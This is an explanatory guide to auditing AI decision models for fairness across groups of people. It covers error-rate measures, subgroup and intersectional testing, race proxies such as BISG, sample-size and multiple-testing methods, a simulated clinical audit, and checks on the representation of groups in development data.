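# Testing AI models for fairness, accuracy, equity and transparency

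## What is tested, and the counts every test starts from

Testing an AI model for fairness means measuring how its decisions and mistakes differ between groups of people. These models usually sort people, for example by ranking job applicants, estimating who will repay a loan, or flagging patients who may need treatment. Researchers first debated numerical tests of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, largely in response to the US civil rights movement, then mostly dropped the subject. They returned to it after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict who will reoffend. Evaluators now also examine a model's accuracy, the data behind it and its published documentation, because fairness is hard to judge without them.

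### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 people. It is right about 95% of the 9,000 who belong to a majority group and about 70% of the 1,000 who belong to a minority. The pooled accuracy, meaning the share of all 10,000 classifications that are correct, is:

(9,000 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.70) / 10,000 = (8,550 + 700) / 10,000 = 92.5%

A buyer who sees only the 92.5% has no reason to suspect that the model is wrong about 5 in every 100 people in the majority and 30 in every 100 in the minority. The minority makes up a tenth of the people but has 300 of the 750 errors. The model's accuracy for the minority has little effect on the pooled figure. If that accuracy fell to 50%, the same as tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, the pooled figure would still be 90.5%. If the model got every member of the minority wrong, the pooled figure would be 85.5%.

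*Fairness*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, warns that any measure calculated over a whole test set, not just accuracy, can hide poor results for a minority behind good results for the majority.

A single accuracy figure also combines different kinds of mistake. If 1% of people have a disease, a model that always predicts "no" will be 99% accurate but useless, because it misses everyone who is ill. Google makes this point about rare outcomes in general. The same model would be 95% accurate in a group where 5% of people have the disease, so a gap in accuracy between two groups may only reflect how common the outcome is in each.

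### Four things to test

Organisations use the words fairness, accuracy, equity and transparency differently, and sometimes define one in terms of another. This table gives working definitions, each chosen because it points to evidence that someone can collect. A subgroup is any set of people for whom an evaluator reports results separately, such as women, or Black women over 60.

| What is tested | Working definition | Question it answers | Evidence it needs |
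|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the model's outputs come to the truth | How often is the model right, and for whom? | The model's outputs for people whose true outcome and subgroup the evaluator knows |
| Fairness | How the model's decisions and errors fall across subgroups | Who gets a yes, and who bears the mistakes? | Decision and error rates for each subgroup, and a reason for caring about one gap more than another |
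| Equity in development data | Whether the data behind the model represents, measures and labels each subgroup well enough to serve it | Could the model have learned to work for this group? | The data itself, or detailed records of who is in it and where the labels came from |
| Transparency | Whether published documents let an outsider see how developers built and tested the model, and what its limits are | Could someone outside check any of this? | The public documentation, which the evaluator compares with a list of what it should contain |

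The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, uses these terms a little differently. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks, fairness covers both equality and equity, and equity extends well beyond the data. NIST gives no single standard of fairness because, it says, perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application. An evaluator who computes only error rates would miss a problem that NIST points out: a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

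NIST uses an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values or "the values accepted as being true". The second half matters in practice because evaluators rarely observe the truth directly and instead rely on a record, such as a diagnosis or an arrest. If the record is wrong more often for one group, every accuracy figure that relies on it will also be wrong more often for that group.

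NIST argues for transparency because it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair. It also says that a transparent system does not necessarily have these qualities. A developer can, for example, document a bad model thoroughly.

The vocabulary is politically contested too. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as well as to misinformation and climate change, from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The web edition carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The arithmetic of the tests will stay the same whatever wording the revision uses.

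### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

Most models that sort people produce a score rather than a yes or a no. The score is often a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of some outcome. To turn scores into decisions, the people who run the model choose a threshold, and any score above it counts as a yes. A person who scores 0.6 gets a yes if the threshold is 0.5 and a no if it is 0.7.

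Once there is a threshold, each person falls into one of four cells. Suppose Group A has 1,000 people, and 500 of them have the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as a disease or failure to repay a loan. The share of a group that truly has the outcome is its base rate, so Group A's base rate is 50%. Moving the threshold does not change the base rate, because it depends only on people's actual outcomes.

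| Group A | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output is yes | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) | 500 |
| Model's output is no | 100 false negatives (FN) | 400 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. "Positive" refers to the model's yes, whether or not the yes is good news, and "true" or "false" to whether the model was right. A false negative is therefore a person who has the outcome and whom the model missed. Five measures follow directly from the counts:

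| Measure | Question | Formula | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all outputs is correct? | (TP + TN) / everyone | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Selection rate | What share of the group gets a yes? | (TP + FP) / everyone | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | Of the people who have the outcome, what share does the model flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who do not have it, what share does the model wrongly flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 100 / 500 = 20% |
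| Positive predictive value | Of the people the model flags, what share has the outcome? | TP / (TP + FP) | 400 / 500 = 80% |

The true positive rate is also called sensitivity or recall, and the positive predictive value is also called precision. People often confuse the two, which happen to be equal in Group A, but the first divides by everyone who is ill and the second by everyone the model flags. An ill patient cares about the true positive rate, the chance that the model will catch the illness, while a patient who has just been flagged cares about the positive predictive value, the chance that the flag is correct.

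Three of the measures equal 80% only because half the people in Group A have the outcome and the two kinds of error are equally common. A higher threshold would make the measures differ. At a stricter setting, for example, the model might flag 300 people who have the outcome and 40 who do not. The selection rate then drops to 34%, the true positive rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the false positive rate falls from 20% to 8%. The positive predictive value rises to 300 / 340, or about 88%, while accuracy falls only slightly, to 76%. Google explains that a higher threshold tends to produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, so precision and recall often move in opposite directions.

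The same model produced both sets of figures, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. A vendor who can choose the threshold can make almost any one of these rates look good. Some measures, such as AUC (how well the scores rank people) and calibration (whether about 30% of people given a 30% risk have the outcome), avoid this problem by evaluating the scores themselves. But someone eventually has to use the scores to make decisions, and the four counts describe how those decisions turn out for people. Fairness metrics compare these counts between groups, which is harder when a second group, Group B, has a different base rate.

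### Three meanings of bias

People tend to call a model biased when its rates are worse for one group than for another. Statisticians, lawyers and the general public mean different things by "biased".

In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A model that overstates everybody's risk by ten percentage points is biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for every group.

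In ordinary speech, bias means that a system treats groups unequally or affects them unequally. This can happen without any statistical error. A hiring model might accurately predict which applicants a firm's managers would have picked, but if the managers preferred men, the model will reproduce that preference. It also does not require ill will. Schwartz and colleagues use the term systemic bias for the effect of institutional procedures that favour some groups, and they observe that it can arise because most people follow existing rules. They also describe human biases in how people read and act on a model's output. Counting the model's errors will not reveal these human biases, which seems to limit most of the tests that evaluators run.

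Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and US courts generally recognise two forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. Courts have used statistical significance tests to judge whether chance could explain a disparity, but federal appeals courts are split on whether a plaintiff must also show that the disparity is large enough to matter in practice. Schwartz and colleagues found that US regulators and courts have no uniform approach to measuring impermissible bias. A gap in selection rates is therefore evidence that a court might consider, and how much weight it gets depends on the court.

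Equal rates do not settle the legal question either. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may be liable for "screen out", where a person does badly on an assessment because of a disability and loses a job opportunity as a result. A test could pass disabled applicants at the same rate as everyone else and still screen out one who could do the job with a reasonable adjustment. Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing groups may miss this.

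### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

What an evaluator can measure depends heavily on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the full system, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including training data, documentation, source code and the developer's test results.

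Developers can have all of this if they kept records, but they also have a stake in the results. According to Casper and colleagues, as of January 2024 developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

Buyers such as hospitals and banks usually see the product's outputs and whatever documents the vendor provides. They have the advantage of their own cases and, in time, their own outcomes. NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and data from a hospital's own patients probably meets that standard better than any data the vendor has.

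Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish two kinds of outside auditor. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, typically under a contract that sets the scope of the audit. A third-party auditor is one that the organisation does not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. Some laws now require audits, but a journalist may have access only to what the public can query.

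Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least get black-box access, which lets them query the system. The evidence this produces is definitely attributable to the system, the same test works on differently built models, and the owner does not have to reveal proprietary code or data. They accept that black-box access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and developers who know the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases.

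Both positions look right, but for different tests. An auditor needs only queries to see whether a language model answers differently when just a name changes. Measuring error rates also requires a set of people whose true outcomes and subgroups the auditor knows, and that set is often harder to get than access to the model. Queries cannot directly show who was in the training set, which an auditor needs to know to test equity in the development data. Casper and colleagues accordingly list data evaluations as possible only with outside-the-box access.

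Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give the national authorities that police the market full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data when the authorities need it for their work. The European Commission's *Article 74*, which reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, sets stricter conditions for source code. An authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and must first have exhausted tests that use the data and documentation or found them insufficient. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

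### The order of work

An evaluator with enough access starts with the design: what the model predicts, which mistakes would do the most harm, and which subgroups to report on. The evaluator then examines, in order, the data, accuracy for each group, fairness metrics, and the documentation. Published guidance broadly follows the same order. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers unwanted bias from a system's inception through design and development to verification. Its chapter on measurement begins with the confusion matrix and covers fairness metrics later.

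The order matters because each step relies on the one before. Fairness metrics compare error rates, so a mistake in the error rates also affects the fairness metrics. Error rates depend on labels, and evaluators can't judge whether the labels are good enough until they decide what the model is supposed to predict. But Schwartz and colleagues describe the life cycle of an AI system as iterative, and an evaluator who finds a low true positive rate for one group will often have to go back to the data to find out why.

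## Choosing the errors, subgroups and sample size

Before computing any metric, an evaluator has to decide which errors matter, which groups to compare, how to tell who belongs to each group, and how many people the comparison needs. These choices largely determine whether a test can find a real gap.

### Which error harms whom

The harm an error does depends on what people do with the model's output. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a scan, a false negative may leave an ill patient untreated, while a false positive usually leads to an unnecessary scan. If a benefits agency uses a model to pick claims for fraud investigation, a false positive is worse for claimants, because an honest person may lose payments during the investigation. An evaluator would therefore compare true positive rates across subgroups for the hospital's model and false positive rates across subgroups for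 the agency's.

A low false positive rate can still affect many people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the model flags 80 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants. Of the 575 people flagged, 495 (86%) are honest.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) is a procedure for auditing clinical risk models. It chooses the measure for three hospital predictions based on who reads the score and what they do next. The table shows these cases alongside the fraud example.

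| Decision the model informs | Most harmful error | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets extra support after leaving hospital | Missing a patient who then deteriorates at home | True positive rate |
| Whom to check at once for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Missing a case, because treatment is urgent | True positive rate, at a fixed rate of alarms |
| How to care for a critically ill patient, given a predicted risk of death | A risk figure that is too high or too low for one group | Calibration |
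| Whose benefit claim to investigate for fraud | Flagging an honest claimant | False positive rate |

The sepsis row fixes the alarm rate because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones. In the third row, doctors use the probability itself when they allocate intensive care or talk to families about the end of life. If the model overstates the risk of death for one group, that group may get less treatment, even if the model ranks patients within the group correctly.

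### Which subgroups to test

Evaluators usually start with characteristics protected by discrimination law, such as race, sex, age and disability, although the list varies by region. They can then add groups for which they have a particular reason to expect the model to fail, such as patients with little recorded medical history. Roy and colleagues argue that a clinical audit limited to race and sex would miss gaps by insurance, income, education, housing and neighbourhood.

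Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a large gap. Suppose a model has these true positive rates, and each of the four inner cells contains the same number of ill people:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| White patients | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Black and White patients together | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model can miss 40% of ill Black women and only 10% of ill Black men, yet show no gap when results are compared by race alone or by sex alone. Real differences rarely cancel out so exactly, but averaging can still hide part of any gap that depends on two characteristics at once. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers describing 63 metrics and identified gaps in how the field handles intersecting characteristics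 and statistical uncertainty.

Intersections quickly become small, however. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. A test set of 10,000 people would have an average of 250 in each, of whom about 12 would have the outcome if the overall rate were 5%. An evaluator can't test every combination properly and has to choose the few that matter most.

The evaluator should make that choice before seeing any results, and write it down along with the measure and the size of gap that would count as a problem. Someone who looks at results for 40 groups before picking which to report can show an alarming gap, or hide one, through selection alone. Exploring the data afterwards is still worthwhile, and software can search for failing groups that nobody listed, but a gap found this way needs confirmation on new data.

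### How evaluators know who belongs to a group

Self-report is the usual benchmark for group membership. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on measuring disparities with imperfect group data, describes it as the gold standard for racial and ethnic identity. But some people decline to answer or conceal their identity because they fear mistreatment. EU rules also restrict the use of sensitive data, and US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages.

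Many evaluators therefore rely on existing records, whose quality varies widely between groups. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared ethnicity records in four English health data sources, the largest covering 47.8 million people, with what the same people reported in the 2021 census. In every source, agreement was at least 96% for White British people and at least 93% for Bangladeshi people, but at most 19% for the category Other Black and at most 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller. Staff sometimes assume a patient's ethnicity, and mistakes may be copied into later records. A hospital using these records could hardly test how well a model works for Gypsy or Irish Traveller patients.

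Wrong labels can also distort a group's average. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) checked 1,271 people in a Minnesota county whose records at some point described them as American Indian or Alaska Native. This was wrong for 225 of them (17.7%), many of whom needed interpreters, mainly for languages from the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia. In any given year, between 39% and 47% of the correctly identified group smoked, compared with 8% to 23% of the misclassified people. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the uncorrected records would have put the group's smoking rate at about 38% instead of 43%.

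For photographs, evaluators often have only an observer's judgement of a person's demographic group. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that densely annotated image collections such as COCO contain limited demographic information, none of it reported by the people pictured. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three annotators labelled each person. All three agreed on perceived gender 92.5% of the time, but on skin tone only 27.1% of the time with a six-type scale and 80% with just two categories, lighter and darker. Even when all three agree, the label may be wrong, since they may misjudge a person's gender in the same way. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, 2023) recommends a diverse set of annotators and more labels per image, because lighting and the annotator's own background both affect perceived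 skin tone.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

When there are no labels at all, US regulators and researchers often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes four steps:

1. Look up the person's surname in a US census table, which gives the share of people with that name in each racial or ethnic group.
2. For each group, find the share of all its members who live in the person's neighbourhood.
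3. Multiply the two shares for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

As a formula, with r for the group, s for the surname, g for the neighbourhood and a sum over all groups r′:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

In a simplified case with two groups, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.4% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname share by the residential share gives 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for Black and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for White, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0006), or 73%. If the same person moves to a neighbourhood where the two residential shares are reversed, the probability falls to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0024), or 14%.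 An evaluator who assigns everyone to their most probable group would now label the person White.

The calculation relies on surname and neighbourhood being unrelated within each racial group, which is not quite true because, for instance, relatives often live near each other. The table also covers only surnames that occur at least 100 times, which leaves out many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

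Surnames reveal little about whether an American is Black or White. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that, of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, only Jackson is held mostly by Black people (53%). BISG therefore relies heavily on the address, and it tends to fail for people who live among neighbours of another race. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) compared BISG labels with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported. BISG mislabelled about 7% of White voters and 34% of Black voters. It mislabelled close to half of Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts.

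### How wrong labels change a gap

Random mislabelling makes groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women, and an evaluator guesses each applicant's sex from their first name. Of the people labelled as men, 20% are women, and of the people labelled as women, 20% are men. If the mislabelling is unrelated to who gets a loan, the evaluator will see:

Labelled as men: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

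Labelled as women: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The observed gap is 12 points, or 0.6 of the true 20. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the general rule:

observed gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Here α is the share of one labelled group that belongs to the other, and β is the same share in the opposite direction. An evaluator who knows both can recover the true gap by dividing. For a comparison of true positive rates, α and β must be the shares among people who have the outcome. If α and β add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the groups.

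Errors in proxies for race do not fit this rule well, because they depend on where people live, and so do many outcomes. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, combined the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. To infer race, they used a version of BISG that also considers first names. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, but it identified only 64.7% of all the voters who had reported being Black.

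By self-reported race, Black voters faced average premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters did. Xin and colleagues calculated that mislabeling voters' race would, by itself, shrink this gap to $1.71. But when they compared actual premiums using the proxy labels, the gap grew to $3.42, probably because both the label and the premium depended on the ZIP code.

Other studies have found proxies that understate the gap. Among about 12,000 applicants for small business loans, Greenwald and colleagues found that the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when they inferred race with BISG and 2.3 points when they classified it from profile photographs. In a separate set of loans, photographs matched self-reported race much more closely than BISG did. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*,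 also conclude that BISG generally understates disparities. Their statistical correction reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on party registration in North Carolina. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place.

An evaluator who has only proxy labels therefore can't be sure whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the measured one. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. Collecting self-reports from even a sample of the people concerned would help, because the evaluator could then measure how the proxy's errors relate to the outcome. Where that is impossible, statisticians can sometimes calculate upper and lower bounds on the gap.

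### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the labels are right, and a model catches 40 of the 50 people in a group who have a disease. Its true positive rate is 80%, but another 50 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, is:

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 80% ± 11 points

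The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many positives. (This formula becomes unreliable with very few positives or rates near 0% or 100%, for which statisticians use other intervals, such as Wilson's.)

The number of people in the test set matters less than the number who have the outcome. At a base rate of 5%, those 50 positives come from a group of 1,000 people. The other 950 count towards the false positive rate, so a false positive rate of 20% would have a margin of error of only about 2.5 points. In medicine, missed cases are often the more harmful error, and they are also harder to measure when few people have the outcome.

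Comparing two groups takes more people again, because both rates are uncertain. To plan a comparison, an evaluator decides on the smallest gap worth finding and on the power, which is the chance that the test will detect a gap of that size if it exists. For 80% power and a test at the 5% significance level, the number of positives in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

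With true positive rates of 80% and 70%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

| True positive rates | Positives needed per group | People needed per group at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 | 1,600 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | 5,800 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | 21,800 |

Errors in group labels raise these numbers further. If one person in five is assigned to the wrong group, a true gap of 10 points will look like 6, and the evaluator will need about 810 positives per group instead of 290.

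### Testing many groups at once

At the 5% level, a test of two groups that don't differ will give a false alarm 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Subgroup tests usually overlap, since Black women count in the tests for Black people and for women. The exact figure will therefore differ, but running many tests still raises the chance of a false alarm.

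The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap is significant only if its p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance, is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. Detecting the gap between 80% and 70% would then take about 550 positives per group.

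Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it accepts some false alarms and limits their expected share of the reported gaps. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The evaluator then finds the last p-value no larger than its limit and reports that gap and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and 0.0125, so if none of the 15 larger p-values meets its limit either, the evaluator reports the first four gaps, compared with only the first under the Bonferroni correction.

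The Bonferroni correction suits an audit in which a single false accusation would do serious harm. For a developer who wants a list of problems to investigate, controlling the false discovery rate is probably better, since missing a gap may do more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

### KAISEN: an audit on simulated patients

Evaluators using real patient data seldom know which gaps are real, so it is hard to tell how often an audit misses one. Roy and colleagues therefore used simulated patients in KAISEN, published in July 2026. They generated three sets of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They grouped the patients by 15 characteristics, including race, sex, age, insurance and housing, and by three combinations of characteristics. The models received none of these characteristics as inputs. In the main setting, they inflated some clinical measurements for disadvantaged patients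 without changing their true risk, so that the models would make different errors for those patients.

KAISEN flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, but Roy and colleagues do not specify the minimum. It compares the true positive rates and false positive rates of every pair of remaining groups and takes the largest gap.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce such a gap. The program shuffles the group labels among patients with the same outcome in the same simulated cohort, which leaves each group's base rate unchanged. It then recalculates the gap, and repeats this 5,000 times. If 50 of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. Roy and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 15 characteristics and 16 diseases.

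They also calculated a minimum detectable effect for each characteristic, meaning the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding, given the number of positives (n) in the smallest group. They assumed a rate of 30%, which gives 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n). With 30 positives, the minimum detectable effect is 33 percentage points. These are some of their results, averaged over the diseases:

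| Characteristic | Largest gap, in points | Positives in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect, in points | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70.3 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |
| Income | 51.1 | 12 | 52 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

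The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had so few positives. Across the 15 characteristics, the size of the gap correlated only moderately with the number of significant results (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78.

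The largest gaps were in the combined groups, but these gaps are also the least trustworthy. In a group with three positives, the true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so chance alone can produce a large gap. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test the combinations and do not claim those gaps as findings.

Each disease had 12,000 patients, but the median group had just 308 in the held-out test data, and 54 of the 78 groups had fewer than 500. In a separate simulation, 8,000 people per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and 12,000 gave an 88% chance.

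The minimum detectable effects are a rough guide at best. Twelve of the 15 characteristics had gaps smaller than their minimum. Roy and colleagues took this as a sign of low power, but seven of the twelve had significant gaps in all 16 diseases. The formula probably underestimates the test's power because it counts only positives in the smallest group, while the largest gap may be between bigger groups or in false positive rates.

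KAISEN is also designed to explain gaps, reduce them and detect new ones. Its diagnostic test correctly classified all 144 cases in which Roy and colleagues specified the right measurements to examine. When they specified the wrong ones, it identified none of 48 model-driven gaps and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22, while recalibrating the scores for each group reduced it in only 19. A monitor for later changes detected 40 of 48 deliberate shifts at its middle setting, but all 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three simulated cohorts. Every patient was simulated, so these results show how the audit behaves but not how common such gaps are in hospitals.

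### When a test finds nothing

The test found no significant gap by age in any disease, but it could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more, so it could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 20 points.

Tests with ordinary sample sizes can also miss real differences between groups. If the true positive rates really are 80% and 70%, and each group has 50 positives, a significance test has about a 21% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" simply because the test set was small.

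The confidence interval for the gap is more informative. If the two observed rates are 80% and 70%, the interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, which is compatible with no gap and with a very large one. To support a claim of fairness, the evaluator should set the largest tolerable gap in advance, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. This usually takes far more data than failing to find a difference.

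When a group is too small, an evaluator can pool data, shrink the group's estimate toward the overall average or collect more data. Pooling data from several years or hospitals can work well if the model and the patients are similar across them. Pooling different groups is riskier. A category such as "other ethnicity" may have enough people for a test, but good results for one group in it can hide bad results for another.

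Shrinkage keeps the groups separate but pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and it pulls small groups the most. Suppose the overall true positive rate is 80%, and the model detects 12 of 20 ill people in a small group, or 60%. If true rates typically vary between groups by about 5 points, a standard shrinkage formula weights the group's own result at 24% and the overall average at 76%, which gives an estimate of about 75%. If the group had 200 ill people and the same observed rate, the estimate would be about 65%. Shrunken estimates are usually more accurate across many groups, but they can understate the problem in the one group where the model really performs badly, so an evaluator should publish the raw counts too.

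Oversampling means collecting extra test data from the small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients and has a 5% base rate, a random sample would need 290,000 patients to include 290 positives from that group, while a sample drawn only from the group would need 5,800. If the evaluator wants only the true positive rate and can find confirmed cases in the records, 290 cases may be enough, provided that they are typical of all cases in the group. When calculating any figure for the whole population, the evaluator then has to weight the group by its actual share of that population. Copying existing records does not help, because it makes the sample look larger without adding information. Collecting new data costs more than pooling or shrinkage, but it is the best option where missing a gap between groups would do serious harm, because it adds information about the group itself.

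## Checking whether the development data serves every group

After choosing the errors and the groups, evaluators can examine the development data, which consists of the training data the model learned from and the test data developers used to judge it. Each of these four checks tests for a different problem, so data can pass one and fail another.

| Check | What the evaluator compares | Warning sign | How the check can fail |
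|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A group's share of the data with its share of the people the model will serve | A ratio well below 1 | The group has enough records, but they are poor |
| Labels | The recorded target with other evidence of the outcome, group by group | People with the same score differ in the real outcome, depending on their group | The other evidence has the same bias |
| Measurement | Readings or annotations with a more accurate reference, group by group | Larger or more one-sided errors for one group | Nobody has a reference, or the group categories are too crude |
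| Selection and missingness | The people at each stage of data collection with those at the stage before | One group drops out more often | People who never enter the data leave no trace in it |

### Representation

The simplest measure is the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which comes from research on clinical trials:

ratio = group's share of the data / group's share of the people the model will serve

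If a group makes up 5% of the data and 20% of the patients, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the group has a quarter of the records it would have in a proportionate sample. Studies of clinical trials often treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate, but this range is only a convention, and a ratio just below 0.8 doesn't mean that a model will fail.

The result depends on which population the evaluator uses as the denominator. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a city's residents, 20% of its diabetes patients and 10% of a diabetes dataset. The group's ratio is 1 if the evaluator divides its share of the dataset by its share of the residents, but 0.5 if the evaluator uses its share of the patients, the people a diabetes model will serve.

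Ratios for widely used datasets can be far from 1. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* cites an estimate that 3.0% of the images in COCO, a popular photo collection, come from Africa and 48.3% from North America. Africa has about 19% of the world's people and North America about 5%, so for a product with users worldwide, the ratios would be about 0.16 for Africa and 10 for North America. Underrepresentation can cause harm. According to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026), models that detect skin conditions often perform worse on dark skin because their developers used data with mostly fair skin.

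Evaluators often can't calculate the ratio. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that most health datasets come from a few countries, and that many record demographic details too poorly for anyone to tell who is in them.

A group can also have a good ratio but very few records. If a group makes up 1% of patients and 1% of 2,000 records, its ratio is 1, but the model has only 20 people to learn from, and perhaps one of them has the disease. A group with a ratio of 0.25 in a dataset of several million may have plenty of records. Evaluators should report counts next to the ratios.

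Small groups have a further disadvantage in training. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, and *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives more weight to patterns common in the majority. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data. Reducing its error rate by 10 percentage points lowers the average by 0.5 points, while reducing everyone else's by 1 point lowers the average by 0.95. If the model cannot do both, training will favour the second.

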